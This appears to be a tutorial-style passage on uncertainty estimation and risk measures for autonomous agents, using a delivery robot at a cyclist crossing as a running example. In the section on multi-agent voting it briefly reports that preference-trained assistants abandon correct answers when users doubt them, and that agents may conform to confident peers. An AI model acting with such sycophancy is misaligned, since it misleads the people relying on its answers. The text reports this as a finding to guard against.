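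Suppose the robot uses a Gaussian process to predict braking distance from speed, and has measured one cyclist at 15 km/h. With a standard kernel that has a length scale of 5 km/h, a starting variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, the remaining variance is 4% of the original at 15 km/h, 65% at 20 km/h and more than 99.9% at 30 km/h. The uncertainty returns to its starting level at speeds far from the measured one, which ensembles and dropout do not guarantee. On one set of traffic data, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* found that a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty also predicted better, as measured by the probability it gave to the actual readings.

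An exact Gaussian process calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. Approximations reduce this time. Ou and colleagues describe one that builds Gaussian processes into the attention layers of a language model, which requires changing and retraining the model.

The variance formula uses the inputs but not the measured outcomes, so the estimate is only reliable if the kernel correctly captures which situations resemble each other. If tyres start to lock at 18 km/h and braking distances jump, the surprising measurements will not widen the robot's range of predicted braking distances unless somebody refits the kernel.

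### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over probabilities. Given the camera image, it might return the parameters 2 and 20, which is equivalent to observing one similar cyclist who failed to yield and 19 who yielded. This method needs the least computation of the four because a single run of one network gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty.

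The width of the predicted distribution is hard to train because each training example shows only whether a cyclist yielded, not how much evidence the network should have had. Beta(2, 20) and Beta(200, 2000) give the same predictive probability of 1 in 11, so training that scores only that probability cannot distinguish between them. Designers add terms to the training objective to determine the width, which then partly reflects those terms.

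Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, cites a 2022 proof by Viktor Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not reward a network for reporting epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Young also criticises deep evidential regression, which predicts continuous quantities, because its formula makes epistemic uncertainty fall as data accumulate, whether or not the data are relevant to the question.

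### A truck at a blind junction

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) built a driving agent that estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. The agent controlled a simulated 12-metre truck that had to cross a junction where obstacles hid some of the traffic. With the rewards converted to losses, a collision or near miss counted as 10 and getting across as −10, which is a gain.

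The agent consisted of ten networks, each of which estimated the whole distribution of future loss for every action. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, the agent averaged the ten distributions and took the variance of the result. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, it took the variance of the ten networks' expected losses. When either variance exceeded a set limit, the truck stopped before the junction if it still could.

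To keep the ten networks from becoming too alike, each was trained on its own random half of the agent's experience, and each one's output was the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. With training, the trainable part comes to cancel the random part wherever there are data. In unfamiliar situations the random part still affects the output, so the ten networks' outputs differ.

After training, Hoel and colleagues tested each agent on 1,000 new episodes in dense traffic and averaged the results over five training runs.

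| Agent | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard single network | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble, moderate aleatoric limit | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble, moderate limits on both | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| Ensemble, strict aleatoric limit | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Adding the epistemic limit to the moderate aleatoric limit eliminated the remaining collisions and added less than two seconds per crossing. A strict aleatoric limit alone also eliminated them, but took another 22 seconds. Zero collisions in 1,000 independent episodes would still be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%.

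They also raised the top speed of the other cars from 15 metres per second, the maximum in training, to 25. Without an epistemic limit, collisions increased with speed. A strict enough limit prevented the increase, but the truck more often failed to cross before time ran out.

The test was easy in some respects, because stopping was nearly always a safe fallback and only speed changed. But the other cars ignored the truck and would not brake for it, which made the test harder. Training took 96 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 12 for the standard network.

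Later, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that disagreement among ensemble members understated their errors in predicting how a robot will move. In the released version, the members shared some of their layers. Members trained separately did about twice as well, but 100 steps ahead their errors were still 5.2 times as large as their disagreement implied. A range of one standard deviation either side of the prediction should contain the truth about 68% of the time, but theirs contained it 15% of the time.

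### Young's two results on ensembles

Young argues that ensemble disagreement is not an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on how the networks were trained. Young proves this for two opposite cases, both of which translate easily to the crossing.

Suppose that in half of all towns 10% of cyclists fail to yield in the rain, and in the other half 90% fail to. Cyclists' behaviour on dry days doesn't show which kind of town the robot is in. Engineers train an ensemble of networks on data from many simulated towns to predict the chance that a cyclist will fail to yield in the rain, using only a dry-day log. Because the log does not help, the best possible prediction is 50%. With enough training, every network learns to predict 50%, and the disagreement between them falls to zero.

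The robot is as ignorant as before, since learning which kind of town it is in would still give it 0.53 bits of information about the next cyclist. In a correct ensemble, half the members would predict 10% and the other half 90%. This ensemble instead looks like the two models that both predicted 50%, so the robot treats its ignorance about the town as chance.

Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on an abstract version of this problem and repeated the experiment ten times. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout. The ensembles' estimate was 0.33 bits early in training but 0.0005 bits at the end, roughly a thousand times too small.

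The opposite case arises when the data leave part of the model undetermined. For example, a linear model might have one weight for speed and another for rain, but be trained only on dry days. The rain input is always zero, so training never changes the rain weight, and each copy of the model keeps the random value it started with. On the first rainy day, the copies' predictions differ by as much as those starting values did.

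In general, if α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and τ is the standard deviation of the plausible true weights, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value. It is four times too large when α is twice τ, and four times too small when α is half τ. Young checked the general formula with 256 linear models that had 60 weights and only 20 training examples. The median error was 1.9%, and the ensemble gave the right variance only when α equaled τ.

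Both results depend on idealised conditions. The collapse requires a single best predictor that every copy approaches, and the formula for random starting weights applies to linear models. Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two cases. Young also argues that more data of the same kind would not always remove epistemic uncertainty, which matters for deciding when an agent should pause to learn.

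Nobody appears to have published a direct reply, but other findings suggest that disagreement can still be useful. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested an ensemble that identifies birds in photographs. The more its members disagreed about the species, the less likely they were to be right (rank correlation of about −0.46 to −0.48). This is compatible with Young's results, since disagreement can indicate which photographs are harder without measuring the uncertainty due to limited knowledge.

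*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between the part of a language model's epistemic loss that an ensemble can access and the part that it cannot.

The random functions in the truck's networks partly fix this problem. Young acknowledges earlier work by Ian Osband and colleagues, who showed that an ensemble can sample from a true posterior if its starting weights come from the prior and training stays anchored to them. But the scale of the random functions still has to be chosen. Hoel and colleagues found that too small a scale made unfamiliar situations hard to detect, while too large a scale made the networks hard to train, and they picked a value by informal search. Ensemble disagreement is therefore best treated as an alarm, with a threshold that engineers tune on unfamiliar cases, rather than as a measure of how much information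 is missing.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't require the network's own uncertainty estimates to be accurate. It measures the network's errors on data not used in training and uses them to build a prediction set. Suppose a network predicts how many seconds a cyclist will take to reach the crossing, and the robot needs a range that contains the true time with 90% probability. The "split" version works as follows.

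1. Train the network on one part of the data and set aside 19 other encounters for calibration.
2. For each of the 19, compute a score, here the absolute difference between the predicted and actual arrival time.
3. Multiply 19 + 1 by 0.9, rounding up if necessary, which gives 18. Sort the scores and take the 18th smallest.
4. For a new cyclist, include every arrival time that would have a score no larger than this.

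If the 18th smallest error is 1.4 seconds and the network predicts that the next cyclist will arrive in 5 seconds, the prediction set runs from 3.6 to 6.4 seconds. A robot that needs 4 seconds to cross should not count on having enough time.

The proof relies on ranking the new cyclist's score, which the robot does not know yet, together with the 19 old ones. If all 20 are equally likely to hold each place in the ranking, the new one has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the prediction set contains the true arrival time. Ties can only increase the coverage. The result holds however bad the network is, although a bad network makes large errors, which widen the set.

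With 19 calibration scores, the robot can achieve 95% coverage by using the largest score. A useful prediction set with 99% coverage would take at least 99 calibration encounters, because with only 19 the formula requires the 20th smallest of 19 scores.

The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the 20 encounters would not change their joint probability. Independent encounters from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. If the 19 calibration encounters took place on dry days and the new one is in the rain, the encounters are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds. It also no longer holds if cyclists change their behaviour in response to the robot.

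Successive words in a text are not exchangeable either, since each depends on those before it. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) adapts the method to text by calibrating on the nearest stored examples, and reports smaller sets of candidate words with better coverage of the actual continuation.

### Average coverage and coverage in each situation

The 90% coverage is an average over all situations. If nine days in ten are dry, a method that covers 98% of cyclists on dry days and only 18% on wet days has 90% coverage overall. The overall figure would not show that the method is too unreliable to use in the rain.

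This problem is worst for rare dangers. Suppose the robot predicts a set of outcomes instead of a range of times, and 5% of cyclists fail to yield. If it predicts only "yields" for every cyclist, its sets have 95% coverage, well above the target, but they miss every dangerous encounter. High coverage indicates safety only if the missed cases are harmless.

The usual remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, such as wet and dry days. This gives 90% coverage within each group, but every group needs at least nine calibration encounters of its own. An agent cannot calibrate this way for each individual situation, because no two encounters are exactly alike. Without further assumptions about how situations resemble each other, guaranteeing coverage for every exact situation would generally require prediction sets too wide to be useful.

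The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 19 scores, a robot may by chance draw mostly easy encounters. For about 8% of samples of that size, its long-run coverage would be below 80%. With 999 scores, coverage would nearly always be between 88% and 92%.

### Single answers from language models

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The simplest measure of its uncertainty is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it produced. This takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial providers do not disclose the probabilities. The measure also does not separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording, since the model divides probability between "north gate" and "the north gate" even though they mean the same thing.

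An alternative is to ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* first groups the answers by meaning, usually with a second model that judges whether two answers imply each other, and then computes the entropy of the groups. Suppose a delivery agent asks eight times where to leave a parcel. Two answers are "north gate", two are "the north gate", two are "use the north gate" and two are "east gate". The entropy of the four wordings is 2 bits. There are only two meanings, with shares of 75% and 25%, so the semantic entropy is 0.81 bits. (The original method weights the groups by the model's own probabilities instead of counting answers.)

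The agent can also ask the model for a confidence estimate. This works with any model and takes at most one extra question, but the estimate is generated text and is not guaranteed to match how often the model's answers are correct.

Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on five models, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming problems. One of their measures is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An uninformative score would get 50%. The results below are for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. "Agreement" is the Deg method, which is based on the similarity between each pair of sampled answers.

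| Method | Trivia | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the whole answer | 60% | 58% | 43% |
| Agreement among samples | 84% | 67% | 61% |
| Semantic entropy | 81% | 60% | 55% |
| Stated confidence | 52% | 47% | 47% |

Deg and a closely related method ranked best overall across the Llama and Qwen models and seven quality measures. Token probability came next, so it is a reasonable choice when repeated sampling takes too much compute. Stated confidence was no better than guessing for this model, though it worked better for the Qwen models.

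Having the models reason in writing before answering improved the average ranking of right and wrong answers by about 5% in trivia and 33% in mathematics, but worsened it by about 2% in programming. Methods designed for written reasoning did not necessarily benefit. On trivia questions with the smallest Qwen model, five of these methods scored between 44% and 54%, while Deg scored 84%.

Four of the five models have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest systems of 2026, and the results for the fifth suggest that Deg may be less reliable with larger models. With DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger, Deg scored 57% in trivia, 68% in mathematics and 41% in programming. One likely reason is that a capable model can make the same mistake every time. Repeated sampling measures only how much a model's answers vary, so if all eight answers name the wrong gate, both the disagreement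 and the semantic entropy are zero.

For models whose internals are hidden, Ulmer trains a second, smaller model to predict from the question and answer whether the answer is correct. Unlike agreement, this method uses information about past mistakes, but it needs questions that have known answers and resemble the ones the agent will face.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers developed nearly all of these methods for single questions. An agent's later steps build on its earlier answers, so a good confidence score for each step does not by itself give the probability that the whole task will succeed.

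## Estimating what other agents will do

A learned model can predict how far a bicycle will travel once the brakes are on, because that depends on speed, tyres and road surface. Whether the cyclist brakes depends on things that cameras don't record, such as whether they are in a hurry, whether they have noticed the robot and what they expect it to do. Unlike a falling branch, the cyclist may also respond to the robot, for example by speeding up when it hesitates.

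Autonomous agents and the people around them are uncertain about what the other will do, as Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating uncertainty*. A pedestrian at a crosswalk wonders whether an approaching vehicle has detected them, whether it will stop and what will happen if they cross anyway. The vehicle has to estimate what the pedestrian is likely to do, and it may change its own behaviour to influence the pedestrian or make them less unsure.

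### Types of cyclist

In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to analyse games in which the players do not know each other's aims or information. Each player has a *type*, which covers everything private that affects their choices. The other players assign probabilities to the possible types and update them with Bayes' rule as they learn more. Players in these *Bayesian games* can therefore treat each other's aims and information like any other unknown quantity.

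Harsanyi also assumed that every player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs. AI researchers often drop this assumption. In *type-based opponent modelling*, a type is just a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Designers write these rules by hand or learn them from logs.

Suppose the delivery robot recognises two types of cyclist. Attentive cyclists make up 90% of the total and fail to yield 1% of the time. Distracted cyclists make up the other 10% and fail to yield 40% of the time. The overall probability that a cyclist fails to yield is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, so GO has an expected loss of 4.9 and the robot goes.

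Now suppose the robot watches for a head turn, which is missing in 20% of attentive cyclists and 80% of distracted ones. If this cyclist does not turn their head, Bayes' rule gives

probability of "distracted" = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

| What the robot has seen | Probability of "distracted" | Probability of not yielding | Expected loss of GO | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
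| Nothing yet | 10% | 4.9% | 4.9 | GO |
| A head turn | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.1 | GO |
| No head turn | 31% | 13% | 13 | WAIT |

The cyclist who does not turn their head is still more likely to be attentive than distracted. The robot waits because distracted cyclists are so much more dangerous that even a 16% chance of meeting one makes GO the worse choice.

This calculation assumes that the head turn matters only as a clue to the cyclist's type. If attentive cyclists who don't look are less likely to yield than attentive cyclists who do, 13% is too low. The model also needs five numbers that the robot can't estimate from its log of 20 encounters. About two of those 20 cyclists would have been distracted, and the log doesn't show which ones.

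### When the true type is not on the list

Bayes' rule only moves probability between the types on the robot's list. Suppose the approaching cyclist is of a type not on the list, a courier who has learned that delivery robots always stop. After looking at the robot and recognising it, the courier rides on 90% of the time. The robot sees the head turn, lowers its probability of "distracted" to 2.7%, and estimates the expected loss of GO at 2.1, when the true expected loss is 90.

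Meeting the same courier repeatedly only partly corrects this. Each time the courier looks and rides on, the odds shift tenfold towards "distracted", and after two such encounters the robot is 92% sure of it. But its estimate of the chance that the courier won't yield can never exceed 40%, the highest rate of any type on the list. The robot now rightly waits, but it wrongly attributes the courier's behaviour to distraction. Sounding a horn to get the courier's attention would achieve nothing, because the courier has already seen the robot.

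One remedy is to add a catch-all type for cyclists the designers did not foresee, perhaps with a 50% chance of not yielding. If the catch-all has a probability of 4%, GO has an expected loss of 6.7 before the robot sees anything else, so the robot goes. At 5%, the expected loss is 7.2, so it waits. The designers cannot determine which probability is right from logs of familiar cyclists.

Another remedy is for the robot to check whether any type on its list explains the behaviour well. The chance that a cyclist looks and then rides on three times in a row is at most 0.05% under either type, so the robot could treat that behaviour as a sign that its list is incomplete.

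An agent may be unaware that another agent exists. *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning About Agents in Multi-Agent Systems* (Singh and Khemani, 2020) extends the logic of possible worlds to this case. In the standard version, agents may be uncertain about facts, but they all know who the other agents are. Singh and Khemani give each agent its own set of possible worlds, and some agents may be missing from those worlds.

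One example is a team of three unmanned vehicles searching for survivors. If one fails, the other two have to remove it from their models and divide up its work. If another vehicle joins, they have to add it. The model keeps the same number of worlds as long as every agent learns of the change and the newcomer has no beliefs yet. If each existing agent wrongly assumes that the newcomer shares its own view, the number of worlds grows at least in proportion to the number of agents.

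These updates start from a truthful announcement that somebody has joined or left, so they would not help the delivery robot with a second cyclist hidden behind a van. Announcements can also be false. Singh and Khemani call false claims about which agents exist "ontological lies". Their example comes from *The Gruffalo*, a children's book in which a mouse scares off predators by describing a monster it believes it has invented.

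### Beliefs about beliefs

The courier keeps riding because of something they believe about the robot. To predict this from the courier's reasons, the robot needs a model of the courier's beliefs, which may include beliefs about what the robot believes.

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi formalised this in 2005 as the *interactive POMDP*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard model of an agent that acts over time without seeing the whole state of the world. The interactive version treats the other agents' beliefs, aims and ways of choosing as part of the unknown state. Those agents may also be modelling the first agent, so designers limit how many levels of this reasoning an agent uses. A level-0 agent does not consider others' reasoning, a level-1 agent treats others as level 0, and so on.

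The amount of computation grows quickly with the depth of nesting. If the robot considers ten candidate models at every level, then with three levels it must solve about 10³ = 1,000 planning problems, each of which may be hard on its own. Cooke and colleagues note that models of almost any relevant environment soon become computationally intractable, so every autonomous agent has to simplify.

Modellers usually stop after one or two levels, partly because deeper levels take more computation and partly because people do not seem to reason much further. In one well-known experiment, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50, so level-1 players choose two-thirds of that, about 33, and level-2 players choose about 22. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, which rarely wins. Colin Camerer,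 Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong estimated in 2004 that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits behaviour in many games. A robot that assumed much deeper reasoning could predict people less accurately.

Deeper nesting also does not correct a bad assumption about level 0. Suppose level-0 cyclists fail to yield 5% of the time. A level-1 robot goes, a level-2 cyclist expects this and yields, and a level-3 robot goes as well. If the rate is 10% instead, the level-1 robot waits, the level-2 cyclist rides on, and the level-3 robot waits. The extra levels turn a small difference in this rate into opposite, confident predictions about who will go first.

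### Widening predictions after a surprise

A cheaper approach is to keep a simple model of the person and track how well it is working. Many robots assume that people usually choose the action that is best for them but sometimes choose another:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action to the person)

A high β means the person nearly always takes the best action, while β = 0 makes every action equally likely. In 2018 Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed that the robot should infer β from the person's movements as it watches. When the person does something that is unlikely under the model, low values of β become more probable and the robot's predictions spread out.

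Suppose yielding has a value one unit higher than riding on in the model. The cyclist then rides on 1.8% of the time if β = 4 and half the time if β = 0. The robot initially assigns a probability of 90% to β = 4 and 10% to β = 0, and it checks at regular intervals whether the cyclist has begun to slow down.

| Times the cyclist has failed to slow down | Probability of β = 0 | Probability of riding on next time | Choice |
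|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.6% | GO |
| 1 | 76% | 38% | WAIT |
| 2 | 99% | 49% | WAIT |

The robot does not need to know why the model failed. The cyclist could be the courier, or someone steering round a pothole that the robot can't see. However, the probability of riding on never rises above 50% in this model. The predictions also widen only after the cyclist first does something unexpected, so the robot gets no warning if the cyclist behaves normally until the last moment.

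Wide predictions can also leave the robot stuck. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot" problem, in which the predicted paths of people in a dense crowd cover all the available space and the robot finds no safe way forward. They argued that predicting each person more accurately would not solve it, because people in crowds make room for one another. A planner that ignores this misses many open paths.

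### When people react to a new policy

People's behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to the robot. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) deal with changes that depend on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce synthetic data for the current conditions, calibrate prediction regions on those data, and add a margin to allow for the model's errors.

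A change that the robot will cause is harder to prepare for, because nobody has reacted to its new policy yet. If the robot uses a conformal prediction region to choose a new policy and people respond to that policy, the new encounters are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the region may stop covering what people do.

Suppose the robot keeps a margin of r metres from each cyclist's predicted path. Cyclists swerve more when the robot passes closer, and 90% of them stay within 2.5 − 0.25r metres of that path. With a cautious margin of 6 metres, the robot finds that 90% of cyclists stay within 1 metre. If it then cut the margin to 1 metre, it would need 2.25 metres to cover 90% of them. Only at 2 metres does the margin equal the distance within which 90% of cyclists stay, and mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*.

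A policy can be the best response to the behaviour it produces in others and still be worse than another policy. Suppose that 30% of cyclists ride on at crossings where they have learned that robots wait, and 3% at crossings where they have learned that robots go. A robot that always waits has an average loss of 7. Its data put the expected loss of GO at 30, so it keeps waiting. A robot that always goes estimates the loss of GO at 3, so it keeps going. Both estimates are correct for the cyclists each robot meets, but the robot that always goes has the lower average loss.

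### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

Two papers from November 2025 use repeated calibration to search for a fixed point. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, start a simulated vehicle with no margin for prediction error and repeat four steps:

1. Run the vehicle with its current margins and record 250 encounters.
2. For each number of steps ahead, find the largest prediction error in each encounter, and use conformal prediction to turn these errors into a threshold.
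3. Move the margins 80% or 90% of the way from their old values to the new thresholds.
4. Stop when the margins barely change.

The convergence proof uses two sensitivities: how much the thresholds change when the other agents' behaviour changes, and how much that behaviour changes when the thresholds change. If their product is below 1, each round brings the system closer to a single fixed point. In the cyclist example the product is 0.25, so every full recalibration cuts the error in the margin to a quarter of its previous size. The second sensitivity may have no useful upper limit if the planner switches abruptly, for example from passing in front of a cyclist to passing behind, although Binny and Dixit argue that the proof's assumptions are mild.

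The tests used two or three vehicles that had to cross paths. In the two-vehicle tests, only one vehicle used the margins, and its prediction regions were allowed to miss the other vehicle's position up to 15% of the time. In the three-vehicle tests, every vehicle used margins, and the allowed miss rate was 10%. Success meant reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Collisions, 2 vehicles | Misses, 2 vehicles | Success, 2 vehicles | Collisions, 3 vehicles | Misses, 3 vehicles | Success, 3 vehicles |
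|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

When the regions were calibrated only once, they were much too large with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, they missed four times as often as the limit allowed. A designer therefore can't assume that an old calibration will err on the safe side when other agents react.

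With three vehicles, repeated calibration alone slightly exceeded the 10% limit and was no more successful than calibrating once. The improvement came from retraining the predictor in each round. The paper's reported improvement of "up to 9.6%" matches the relative increase from 88.5% to 97.0%, a difference of 8.5 percentage points.

The three-vehicle margins without retraining also began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point, so meeting the stopping rule does not prove that behaviour has settled. The guarantee also does not cover the rounds before the fixed point, when collisions are acceptable in a simulator but not among real cyclists. With two vehicles and no retraining, the collision rate fell from 42.5% to zero after one update, rose to 6.5% after the next, and ended at 0.5%.

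### Allowing for the reaction in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep every round safe. They assume that the designer knows one margin large enough to be safe at the start. After each batch of encounters, the robot calculates q, the margin that would cover current behaviour. The next margin must cover q plus the most that behaviour could change in response to the update:

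new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

Here κ combines how strongly the robot's plan depends on its margin with how strongly the other agents' paths depend on the plan. When q is no larger than the old margin, the smallest solution is

new margin = (q + κ × old margin) / (1 + κ)

For the robot among cyclists, κ is 0.25, the old margin is 6 metres and q is 1 metre. The new margin is (1 + 1.5)/1.25 = 2 metres, which is what the cyclists' new behaviour requires. When q is larger than the old margin, the formula becomes (q − κ × old margin)/(1 − κ), and κ must be below 1.

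Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues adapt adversarially robust conformal prediction, which protects a prediction set against an attacker who can alter the data by a limited amount. They treat the robot's own policy update as the attack. In their experiments, each calibration had at least a 95% chance of producing a large enough safety margin. With such a margin, the next run would be safe with at least 90% probability, provided the planner could find a plan that respected the margin.

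Convergence requires a stricter condition than safety does. In the worst case, each update multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3.

In the first experiment, a simulated pedestrian moved away from a car, but the car's predictor ignored this reaction. The robust method shrank the margin until it settled near 0.78, and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When the car used q directly as its next margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds, then recovered. Two methods that calibrated only once ended with margins of about 0.54 and almost no coverage.

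The second experiment put one quadcopter among five others. Its margin fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one update and about 1 after five, and its score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. However, all the methods compared avoided collisions in every test run, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reduce unnecessary caution, but it provides little evidence about safety. The experiment also used κ = 0.6, for which the worst-case multiplier is 3, so the convergence proof does not explain why the margin settled.

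Finding κ is the hardest part in practice. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical limit on the other agents' reaction grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If a small difference in someone's path could grow by 10% per step, it could be 117 times larger after 50 steps, and a margin that large would be useless. The researchers suggest estimating the sensitivities from data, which adds another chance of error.

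The 95% figure also applies to each calibration separately. Over 20 rounds, the probability that all the calibrations succeed is only guaranteed to be at least about 36%, unless the designer requires a higher probability of success for each one.

The second method is the better starting point for a robot that must learn among people, because it accounts for how they will react before it changes the policy. Binny and Dixit's method is easier to use in a simulator because it needs no estimate of κ. Neither paper tests its method on people. Both assume that other agents respond only to the robot's current policy, but cyclists may remember how the robot behaved last month.

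### Agreement among language-model agents

Language-model agents influence one another directly, because one agent's output often becomes part of another's input. Designers sometimes have several agents discuss a question and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Lin and colleagues explain that this is justified when the agents' errors are independent, because each agreeing vote is then separate evidence and multiplies the odds that the answer is right.

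Suppose five agents vote on whether a parcel should go to the north gate or the east gate. The two gates are equally likely beforehand, and each agent is right 80% of the time. If the agents judge independently, each vote for the north gate multiplies its odds by 4, so five votes give odds of 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. If four of the agents only copied the first, the five votes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is 80%.

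Agents can end up copying one another when an early, confident and wrong message spreads through the group, much as an early error can carry through one agent's run. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Huang and colleagues (2026) that reconstructs which agents read which messages, tests whether each agent would have voted the same way without those messages, and gives less weight to votes that would have changed.

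Training may make this problem worse. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that assistants trained on human preferences may abandon a correct answer when a user doubts it, because human raters reward agreement. Lin and colleagues cite this finding and suggest that a confident message from another agent could have a similar effect. Some debate methods pass confidence scores between agents to give reliable agents more influence, but this could also encourage the others to conform.

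Agents that never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they run on similar models. Suppose that on 10% of questions a shared flaw makes all five agents choose the wrong gate. On the rest, each has an independent 11% chance of error, so each is right 80% of the time overall. A unanimous vote is right only 83% of the time, compared with 99.9% for fully independent agents.

With ten such agents, a unanimous vote is right only 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least one agent would often disagree, so unanimous agreement makes a shared flaw more likely.

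Agreement among agents is stronger evidence when their errors have different causes, for example because they use different models or sources. In a 2026 study of medical questions, Lin and colleagues report that a panel of specialist agents with consistency checks improved calibration because the specialists' errors were more independent than those of copies of one general model. A delivery agent trying to confirm the gate would probably learn more from checking the customer's original instructions than from asking nine more copies of itself.

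## Turning uncertainty into a risk figure

Once the robot has probabilities for what the cyclist will do, it has to turn them into a number it can compare with the loss of 7 from waiting. Different methods can lead to opposite decisions from the same probabilities. After one failure in 20 encounters, correct calculations can give a risk figure for GO of 0, 9.1, 25, 90.9 or 100.

### Four measures of a possible loss

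Let L be the loss from an action and p(s) the probability of state s. Four measures are in common use:

- expected loss = sum over states of p(s) × L(s)
- failure probability = P(L > c), where c is the largest acceptable loss
- VaR at level α = the smallest z for which P(L > z) ≤ α
- CVaR at level α = (1/α) × the integral of VaR at level t, for t from 0 to α

*Value at risk* (VaR) at 5% is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds in at most 5% of cases. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 5% is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases.

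With a uniform prior and 20 encounters, the probability that the cyclist will not yield is 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

| Measure | GO | WAIT | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 9.1 | 7 | WAIT |
| Probability of a loss above 50 | 9.1% | 0% | WAIT |
| VaR at 10% | 0 | 7 | GO |
| VaR at 5% | 100 | 7 | WAIT |
| CVaR at 10% | 90.9 | 7 | WAIT |
| CVaR at 5% | 100 | 7 | WAIT |

A collision has a probability of 9.1%. This is below 10%, so VaR at 10% is zero, but above 5%, so VaR at 5% is 100. CVaR at 10% is the average over the worst 10% of cases, which consist of the 9.1% in which the cyclist rides on and another 0.9% in which they yield. That average is (9.09 × 100 + 0.91 × 0)/10 = 90.9.

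Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist explain in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* that CVaR is, in general, a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. Textbooks often describe it as the average of just the losses beyond VaR, which is right for continuous distributions but would give 100 here.

There is also a convenient way to compute both figures at once, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. CVaR is the minimum over z of

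z + (average amount by which L exceeds z) / α

and VaR is a value of z that achieves this minimum. For GO at 10%, z = 0 gives 9.09/0.1 = 90.9 and z = 100 gives 100, so CVaR is 90.9 and VaR is 0. CVaR is never lower than VaR, so an agent that keeps its CVaR low also keeps its VaR low.

### What each measure leaves out

Expected loss does not depend on how the losses are spread, so a certain loss of 7 counts the same as a 7% chance of losing 100 or a 0.07% chance of losing 10,000. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that an autonomous car does not crash on average. They also consider the worst-case rule too cautious for driving.

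Failure probability treats all losses above the limit c alike, so it counts a scratched wheel the same as a death if both exceed c. Majumdar and Pavone use two controllers for the same robot to show that VaR has a similar weakness.

| Probability of the outcome | Loss, controller A | Loss, controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.99 |
| 20% | 3 | 10,000,000,000 |

VaR at 30% is 2 for controller A and 1.99 for controller B, so a robot that minimises VaR picks B. But CVaR at 30% is about 2.7 for A and 6.7 billion for B. As Simeone notes, VaR constrains how often failure happens but not how severe it is.

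CVaR depends only on the worst fraction α of cases, so it cannot distinguish two actions that differ only in the other cases. It is also hard to estimate from a short log. The worst 10% of 20 encounters is two encounters, and one more failure would double the estimate.

### The coherence axioms

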